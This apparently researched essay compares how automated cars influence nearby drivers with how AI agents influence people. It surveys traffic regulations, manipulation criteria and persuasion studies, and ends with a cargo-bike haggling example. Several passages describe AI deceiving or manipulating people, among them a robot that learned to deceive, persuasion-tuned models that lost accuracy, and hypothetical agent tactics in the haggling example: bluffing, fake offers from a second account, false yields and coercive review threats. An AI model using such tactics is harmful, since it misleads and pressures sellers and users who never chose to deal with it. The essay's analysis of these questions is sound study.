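
An ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry had published twenty rules in 2017. They aren't binding, and people mostly remember them for saying that software must not choose victims by age or sex, a rule the 2021 law adopted. But the commission also wanted designers to program cars to drive in a "defensive and anticipatory" way. It said that guidance on programming should be public and that a suitable independent body should review it. Few companies publish such guidance on how assertively their cars drive.

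### Federal and Californian rules

American federal safety standards mostly concern equipment, such as brakes and lights, and leave driving behaviour to the states. NHTSA can still seek a recall if software creates an unreasonable risk, as it did over Tesla's rolling stops. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for public comments on the draft UN text, partly to inform possible domestic rules. Treaty members are expected to start the process of adopting the text, but any member can decline if it gives written reasons. No federal rule currently limits how much an automated car may slow the driver behind it.

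California regulates more closely, requiring a company to certify before deployment that its cars can obey the state's vehicle code, except where breaking a rule makes their occupants or other road users safer. That exception might cover a car that swerves across a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist, but it is harder to apply to one that breaks a rule so that its passengers arrive sooner.

Since July 2026, a state law has let police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance for violations like the Waymo's U-turn in San Bruno. This works for obvious violations, but an officer is much less likely to notice a merge that makes one driver brake, and would still have to argue that the merge wasn't reasonably safe.

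### What each kind of rule can catch

| Rules | How they judge influence | May another driver have to slow? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | By manoeuvre | Yes, if traffic requires it, by braking at up to 3 m/s² |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles (2022 text) | By manoeuvre | Preferably not, with the same limit |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Mainly by comparison with a careful driver | Yes, within normal interaction, if Britain's proposed guidance stands |
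| British Act and draft principles | By comparison with a careful driver | Unclear, because the Highway Code advises against it |
| German traffic law | By outcome and necessity | Yes, if unavoidable and not substantial |
| Californian traffic law | By outcome | Yes, if reasonably safe |
| US federal standards | Not at all, apart from safety defects | No limit |

A test based on outcomes detects crashes and near misses but not a merge that delays another driver by three seconds. Comparing the car with a careful driver covers that merge in principle, but two examiners could easily disagree about it. A limit on braking is much easier to check, but it applies only to the manoeuvres that the rule-writers anticipated, and a limit of 3 metres per second squared still allows firm braking that most drivers would notice.

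Unlike a human driver, a planner can aim for a particular rate of braking in the car behind. If it maximises its own reward, and harder braking by others gets its passengers through sooner, its best plan will often be to make them brake exactly as hard as the limit allows. Regulation 157 is meant to prevent this by requiring the car to *aim* not to slow anyone. Examiners could test that by checking whether the car chooses a slightly slower route that leaves everyone else undisturbed.

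### Do fleets need rules of their own?

The case for leaving the rules alone is fairly strong. A driver who has to brake is affected in the same way whether a person or a program cut in, so the same duty should apply to both. If automated cars had to be more cautious than other cars, drivers could take advantage of them at less risk. One respondent quoted in Britain's consultation warned that overcautious automated cars might make human drivers more aggressive. Fixed limits can also be wrong for places they weren't designed for, as a motorway limit might be on a city street. A careful-driver test can adapt to the situation, and regulators can already investigate or withdraw a car that drives badly.

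That argument applies to one merge at a time, but a company sets the merging style for all its cars. Suppose 3,000 robotaxis each make 20 merges a day, and each merge delays another driver by two seconds. The delays add up to about 33 hours a day. Human drivers on the same trips would have delayed others too, so we can't conclude much from that total alone. But if an overnight update raises the average delay to three seconds, other drivers lose nearly 17 more hours a day, and every merge may still be legal.

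Software could also use the work on social value orientation to pick out the drivers most likely to give way. No single merge would look wrong, so neither a traffic officer nor the drivers who kept having to give way could detect the pattern.

Tests before launch may miss such effects. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator can match reality for one way of driving and fail for another, because a new manoeuvre may confuse people in ways nobody modelled. So if a regulator approves a cautious car based on simulations, those results may not hold after a software update makes the car more assertive.

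One proposal before the UN forum would visibly distinguish automated cars from others by requiring lamps at the front and rear to show that software is driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists it as an October 2026 discussion paper, which aims to promote social acceptance and make traffic management and enforcement easier. The lamps would help a driver understand who had just cut in and whom to complain to, but they would also show everyone which cars are likely to yield.

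Reporting rules would do more to address the fleet problem, and they wouldn't require automated cars to drive more timidly than people do. Regulators could make every company publish figures on how drivers near its cars brake, which Waymo could already release, alongside figures for human drivers on the same roads. Companies would also have to show that their cars don't impose more on drivers who the software predicts will give way.

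Much of what this requires already exists or is on its way. Britain's transport secretary must report every year on how automated vehicles perform, and the new UN regulation requires monitoring after launch. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules the beginning of a framework that will need refinement.

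The record-keeping requirements are the weak point. Under the original EU text, a vehicle must keep its record of when a lane change began only if an event such as a detected collision, an emergency manoeuvre or an aborted lane change follows within 30 seconds. A car that merges smoothly but causes two other cars to collide behind it may therefore not have to keep any record. The remedy suggested for liability cases is to keep a record whenever a nearby driver brakes hard, which could be added to the list of triggers.

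## How far the driving cases carry over to AI agents

An examiner can measure how hard an automated car makes the driver behind it brake. AI agents are systems, usually built on a language model, that pursue goals over many steps and act through tools. They also change what people do, but mostly through words, and there is no unit for measuring that influence. Some researchers think road traffic can help us understand it, because people on the road already deal every day with software that acts on its own.

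### From traffic to six kinds of relationship

Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026) draw the comparison most directly in *Relational Archetypes*. They start from traffic modulation, the way automated vehicles change the speed and congestion of the traffic around them, as the cars in the Nashville test were meant to do. They argue that mixed traffic provides real data on how people and autonomous technology coexist, and that the lessons may extend to AI agents. They add that an automated vehicle could count as an agent in a technical sense.

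Lorente and colleagues then build a list of relationships between people and AI. They start with four from Shi and colleagues, who surveyed 291 papers on generative AI in 2023 and found that people engage with it in passive, deterministic, assistive and cooperative ways. None of these covers conflict, which driving research has long included, so Lorente and colleagues add competition, where each side's goals get in the way of the other's, and confrontation, where the conflict becomes a dispute.

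| Relationship | What the agent does in their example |
|---|---|
| Passive | Filters a person's email notifications in the background |
| Deterministic | Runs a fixed routine, such as regular backups |
| Assistive | Summarises meetings or organises files |
| Cooperative | Analyses data while a human expert guides it |
| Competitive | Writes code that junior developers would otherwise write |
| Confrontational | Deletes online comments against their writers' wishes |

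One agent can have several of these relationships at once. The coding agent assists a senior engineer while competing with a junior one, much as a robotaxi assists its passenger while competing with a taxi driver for fares. This is the paper's most useful idea because it means nobody can judge an agent's influence by asking only the person it works for.

The paper contains no new experiment, and Lorente and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether the six relationships match how people really use agents. Their argument also relies on traffic less than it appears to, because the two added categories come from general definitions of cooperation and competition, not from findings about traffic modulation. The categories describe whether goals agree, not how one side influences the other. An agent that competes with a junior developer by writing better code hasn't influenced that developer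 in the sense used here, while an agent that assists its user might also manipulate them.

Lorente and colleagues also suggest that designers of agents could learn from automated cars, which they describe as defensive and cautious. That description has become less accurate, because Waymo has been making its robotaxis more assertive since 2025.

Sagheb and colleagues reason in the other direction, from AI agents to robots. They say AI agents have already affected elections and consumer habits, and expect robots to have similar effects as they spread. In their theory, influence requires interdependence, a condition that isn't specific to driving. The robot's performance must depend on what the person does, and the person must be willing to change in response. A purchasing agent and a seller meet this condition, but an agent that makes backups doesn't.

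Their experiments are a narrower basis for generalising. Each paired one robot with one person, and they call the influence of one robot on several people an open question. They also studied influence through a robot's actions and set aside what they call influence by design, which works through features such as its posture or appearance. A chatbot's tone and persona are design in this sense and may account for much of its effect on people.

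Zgonnikov and colleagues hope their nudge will inspire designers of other agents that have to share space with people, but they call the example speculative. They also think their modelling approach probably suits only choices between two options in highly structured places such as roads. Those conditions nearly hold when a hospital robot meets a nurse at a doorway, but not when an AI talks with someone about a pension.

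### Europe's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of influence since 2 February 2025. Article 5 forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. This ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

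The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect, so a company can't escape the ban just by saying it meant well. But the word "purposefully" still leaves room for argument about what a machine intends. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), a comment on the draft law, proposed interpreting the word using Carroll and colleagues' ideas of incentive and intent, which would separate purposeful manipulation from incidental manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists other places to look for intent, such as the designers' aims, the product's purpose or the user's wishes. A court could instead consider only what effect was foreseeable, as it does in a negligence case.

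The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban in February 2025. Under their broad view, a system can use manipulative techniques even if nobody intended it to. It may have picked them up from its training data, or learned them because the people who rate its answers approved of them. The guidelines contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people able to decide for themselves.

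On a plain reading, the ban on manipulative AI in Article 5 of the EU AI Act doesn't cover how a car drives. An annex to the Act lists older product rules, and vehicle approval law is in one part of that list. When AI is a high-risk safety component of a product covered by that part, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 5 isn't one of them. If a talking assistant in the same car pressed the owner to buy a subscription, the ban could apply, because the assistant wouldn't be a safety component.

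Most merges would be acceptable anyway, because the driver who brakes understands the situation and loses only a few seconds. A car that slowed as if to yield and then sped up would be harder to justify, because it would mislead the other driver and risk a collision, which is a significant harm.

### What developers ask of their models

Companies that build AI agents also publish their own rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, included a commitment not to allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". OpenAI has since revised the Spec and published the current version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company revised it because models now take more consequential actions and have to use judgement when their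 instructions don't cover a situation.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes two that bear on influence. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model does as well as what it knows, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one and found the red lines unchanged.

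In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines their agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The Berkeley planner does something close to this, because it computes the driver's best response and plans as if the driver had already chosen it.

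Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to influence people through techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

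The test works quite well on the driving cases. A car that edges over to merge could announce its plan without losing anything, because drivers can already see it. The drone that earned a bonus for keeping people unsure would lose its advantage if it told them when it would back off.

These documents describe what the companies want, and OpenAI said in 2025 that its models didn't yet fully match the Spec. They also deal mostly with the user. Under the 2025 Spec, text that an agent receives from outsiders has no authority by default. That stops a seller from giving orders to a buyer's agent, but it doesn't settle what duties the agent has to the seller. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 version moved the rule on controlling side effects from a level that nobody can override to one that users can override, although this may change little in practice.

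Anthropic's constitution is more explicit about how Claude should treat the other party in a negotiation. Claude should be honest and considerate towards them "without representing their interests in the negotiation". In the driving planners' terms, Claude would put a small courtesy weight on the price the other side gets and follow a firm rule against misleading moves.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

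Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Incentive and intent help to tell whether a merging car influences another driver deliberately or as a side effect. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm is the hardest of the four to define, because people disagree about which changes are bad.

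They suggest finding incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's actions, through everything those actions affect, to its score. The system has an incentive to control something if a path from action to score runs through it. In a merge, one path runs from the car's steering to the other driver's speed and then to the car's progress. For a chatbot that a company trains on user ratings, one path runs from the reply to the user's opinion of it and then to the rating. The rating is supposed to measure how good the reply was, but the diagram shows that a reply can also score well by swaying the user without being good. For example, Carroll and colleagues mention that an authoritative tone might win approval for a wrong answer.

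Intent is much easier to establish for a planner than for a language model. On one definition they cite, borrowed from criminal law, a system intends a result if

- it could have acted differently,
- it can observe whether the result occurs,
- it foresees that its action will cause the result,
- the result benefits it.

The Berkeley planner meets all four conditions, since its software calculates the other driver's braking before it chooses the merge. Nobody can look up a language model's predictions of how people will react, because any model of the world it has is implicit in its internal numbers. Interpretability research, which tries to read those numbers, may eventually help. For now, if companies had to save their software's predictions, a court could learn a lot about a merge but much less about a conversation. An agent's written reasoning is the closest thing to a record of its predictions,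 but it may leave out what mattered.

Covertness helps to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. When a person knows about the influence, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion if the person meaningfully agrees to it and coercion if they don't. They also cite a definition of coercion as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one. On that definition, a car that is already halfway into a lane coerces the driver beside it. The term sounds harsh for an everyday manoeuvre, but it fits because the driver's judgement is unimpaired and the car has left them only one acceptable choice.

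Open influence can still be harmful, though. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman point out that a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target sees what is going on. True statements can also mislead. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to stop a friend from boarding a plane talks about real, recent crashes. A rule for agents that banned only secrecy and false statements would permit both tactics.

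### When a system changes what people want

A driver who brakes for a merging car still wants the same things afterwards, but an AI system that deals with somebody every day can change their tastes. If the system's score depends on those tastes, that makes the score unreliable.

Take an invented video service that earns a point for every point of satisfaction its user reports each month. The user starts out rating documentaries at 8 and short, angry clips at 5. After a month of clips, the user's taste shifts, and they rate clips at 9 and documentaries at only 3. Over *n* months, the service can earn

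documentaries: 8*n*

clips: 5 + 9(*n* − 1) = 9*n* − 4

Clips earn more once *n* is greater than 4. A service that plans one month at a time shows documentaries, but one that plans a year ahead earns 104 with clips and 96 with documentaries, so it shows clips and changes the user's tastes. By the user's original tastes, that year of clips was worth only 60. By their new tastes, it was worth 108, and a year of documentaries would have been worth 36. Documentaries are better by the original tastes and clips are better by the new ones, and the service determined which tastes would be used to judge its choice.

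Longer planning therefore makes the problem worse, as Carroll and colleagues warn. They note that several platforms were considering long-term measures of success, originally in part to reduce clickbait. Sagheb and colleagues' planner also looks ahead over a series of encounters, but it aims to change a driver's habits on the road, not what the driver values.

One remedy is to compare the user's tastes with how they would have developed without the system. But someone has to define "without", which could mean a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed. Sun and colleagues' courtesy term has the same weakness, since the manufacturer picks the baseline, which affects how courteous the car is. Forbidding all influence isn't workable either, because a program that teaches mathematics is useless unless it changes what students believe.

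Carroll and colleagues prefer to ask people about the change itself. A service could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month and keep to the answer, then ask later whether they approve of how their habits have changed. The first answer is more reliable, because a user whose tastes the service has already shifted may sincerely approve of the change. Companies that earn money from time users wish they hadn't spent have little reason to ask. *Manipulation and the AI Act* notes that each loss can be as trivial as a load of laundry left undone, but that the total over years is large.

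### How well AI persuades, and at what cost to accuracy

Experiments on persuasion show how strong these effects can be in a single conversation. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants reported their views before and after a conversation in which the model argued for one side. The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made.

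Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a larger model each had only a small effect. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions by up to 27%. In one training method, a second model predicted how persuasive each of several candidate replies would be, and the chatbot sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. The Berkeley planner chooses a merge in much the same way.

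The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more claims, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The instruction didn't ask for falsehoods. Losey and Sadigh's table-laying robot had also come to deceive people without being told to, because its reward depended on what people did and not on whether they were right.

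A month later, more than a third of the change in people's views remained. However, the participants were paid, and a person with other things to do might stop after two messages. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so today's may be more persuasive, more accurate or both.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz, which makes the harm easy to measure. The 1,242 participants included quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders, who earned money for persuading them. For some quiz takers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the human persuader. Quiz takers chose the answer the model argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Compared with people who answered alone, quiz takers were about 12 percentage points more accurate when the model argued for right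 answers and about 15 points less accurate when it argued for wrong ones.

The model's skill at persuasion helped or harmed people depending on its assigned goal. Similarly, the Berkeley planner used one algorithm to produce both a generous gesture at a junction and an abrupt merge. The model's lead over the human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on, which suggests that people began to discount its arguments.

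Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly in 2026, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Their model could change people's beliefs and behaviour on public policy, finance and health. But how often it used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict how much those beliefs and behaviours changed. A regulator who counted only such tactics in transcripts could therefore miss the conversations that did the most damage.

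### What carries over from the road

Agents depend on people much as a merging car depends on the driver beside it. A sales agent succeeds only if somebody buys, and a scheduling agent only if colleagues accept the time it proposes. Rewarding an agent for such results gives it an incentive to change what those people do. A sales agent rewarded for completed sales may pressure customers without being told to, just as a car that searched for the fastest merge made drivers brake even though its engineers hadn't told it to.

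Both kinds of system can also influence people with only a crude model of them. The Berkeley planner moved ten drivers in the intended direction with a model fitted to somebody else, and the chatbots in Britain hardly needed personal information. An agent is therefore not safe just because it knows little about the person it is talking to.

The comparison is most convincing for people who never chose to deal with the system. A user can pick an agent, adjust it or cancel the subscription, but a landlord who receives the agent's emails can do none of this, and neither can a driver who brakes for a robotaxi. Agent companies, like robotaxi companies, get ratings from their users but not from the other people their systems deal with. Zgonnikov and colleagues cite a related concern that even the most mundane decisions by cars have large effects when a whole fleet makes them.

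People will adapt to AI agents too. If a company's purchasing agents always concede eventually, sellers will learn to wait, just as some drivers go first at stop signs because they know a Waymo will stop. The company could make its agents less predictable, but that would also make them harder for honest sellers to deal with.

### Where agents differ from cars

Everyone on the road is supposed to know the traffic rules. Right of way gives drivers a shared idea of who should go first, so a driver who loses their turn can say what they lost. Bargaining has few such rules. Neither the buyer nor the seller has priority in setting the price, so a seller who gets less than they hoped for may have lost nothing they were entitled to.

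Drivers can also see each other's moves, such as a car already halfway across the line. An agent's message that it can't pay any more is not proof, because an agent with plenty of money left could write the same sentence. Honest commitments and bluffs therefore look different more often on the road than in messages.

The law makes up for some of this. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to design such systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Automated cars in Europe don't yet have to carry lamps that show other drivers the car is automated. But the seller can know that an agent is AI and still not know whether it is bluffing.

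Most encounters in traffic last seconds, and the harm to worry about is a crash, which people can see and count. An AI agent may talk to the same person for years. If it slowly makes them more dependent on it or less willing to hear other views, each message may look fine on its own, and there may never be an incident that anyone would report.

Refusing an agent is usually safer than refusing a car, though. A person can close a conversation or wait a day before replying, while a driver has a second or two to react and may be hit. A car merging into dense traffic sometimes has to influence another driver or stay on the ramp, and it has few ways to explain itself. An agent can nearly always ask, give its reasons and wait for an answer, so it can rarely justify pressure as necessary.

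Agents often act for the person they influence, which a merging car never does for the driver beside it. A user might ask an agent to nag them about exercise or hide their social media until the evening, and that consent makes the influence much easier to defend. But an agent that seems loyal may have a hidden conflict of interest. OpenAI notes that users may not see the instructions a developer has given the model, and that users' goals may differ from the developer's. A shopping assistant that favours one brand without telling the user exploits the user's trust that it is acting for them, a kind of trust that drivers don't place in a merging car.

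Because of these differences, we can't use results about braking and gaps to decide what an agent should be allowed to say. The driving research is more useful for working out who an agent affects and what its reward gives it an incentive to do.

### An agent haggles over a cargo bike

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a used cargo bike from a private seller. The same model is available elsewhere for £820, so the user shouldn't pay this seller more than that. The agent treats every price from £600 to £900 as equally likely to be the lowest the seller would accept. The figures are invented.

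The agent could open at £710 and say, truthfully, that the user can get another bike for £820 and will decide by the evening. This resembles a car that edges towards the line while it still has room to move back. The seller can see the pressure and can make a counter-offer or wait for another buyer, and the deadline is fair if the user really does plan to decide by then.

The agent could also say that £710 is its final offer and mean it, like the driver who disables their own steering wheel. Of all the possible final offers, £710 gives the user the highest average gain:

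average gain = (820 − *p*) × (*p* − 600)/300

The first bracket is what the user saves at price *p*, and the fraction is the chance that the seller accepts. The table compares this with an agent and a seller who reveal their limits and set the price halfway between them whenever a sale would benefit both.

| | Chance of a sale | User's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the difference | 73% | £40 | £40 |
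| One final offer of £710 | 37% | £40 | £20 |

The final offer saves the user £110 per purchase instead of an average of £55, but half the sales fall through, so on average the user gains nothing and the seller loses £20. The exact tie depends on prices being evenly spread. It also assumes that the seller reveals their limit honestly, which the agent can't count on. Still, Bansal and colleagues found a similar result for cars, where the most selfish car did no better than a more considerate one.

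If the agent is allowed to pay £820 but claims that its limit is £710, it is lying. Many people who haggle would say this is acceptable because every seller expects some bluffing about limits. That defence is reasonable between two people at a market stall, but weaker for an agent that might tell the same lie to thousands of sellers a day. The agent also doesn't need to lie, because it can decline to reveal its limit.

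An agent that knew this seller's lowest price could offer slightly more and nearly always have its offer accepted. It therefore has a reason to find out that price, perhaps by sending low offers from a second account with no intention of buying. The probing car did much the same when it drifted towards a lane it didn't need. In this case, the seller wastes an evening replying to fake offers. Asking the seller directly what they would accept takes far less of their time and involves no deception.

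A false yield would go further. Suppose the agent agrees to pay £800, and the seller turns away another buyer who offered £780. An hour before collection, the agent lowers its offer to £740 because of a scratch that was clearly visible in the photographs. The seller accepts because they expect only £700 from advertising the bike again. The user saves £60, and the seller gets £40 less than if the agent had never written.

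This is more objectionable than the brief slowing in the Delft experiment, where the car did arrive a little later and drivers on average allowed for about the right amount of time. The agent's concession was worth nothing to the seller and served only to remove the seller's other option. If the agent planned this, the tactic meets all four of Carroll and colleagues' criteria for manipulation. The case would be different if the user arrived and found a cracked frame that the advertisement hadn't mentioned, because the lower offer would then reflect something the agent hadn't known.

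The AI Act might not help this seller, since £40 is unlikely to count as significant harm. But the ban also covers harm to a group of people, and an agent that did this to 10,000 sellers would cost them £400,000 in total. Anthropic's constitution rules out the tactic whatever the amount, because it requires honesty towards the other party.

Now suppose the seller backs out after agreeing to £800 because someone else will pay more. The agent could write an accurate review, the closest equivalent to sounding a horn. It could instead add the seller to a list shared with the company's other agents, so that all of them offer less or reply slowly. This would be like the bridge car's punishment carried out by a fleet with a shared record, and it would have the same faults. The company would be the only judge, and the seller might have had a good reason for backing out or might share the account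 with someone else. Threatening to post a bad review unless the seller honours the original price would be coercion, even if the review were accurate.

The user still needs a bike, and the agent can buy the other one for £820, £20 more than the sale that fell through. This will do little to deter the seller from doing the same thing again, but the marketplace can deal with repeat offenders after hearing from both sides.
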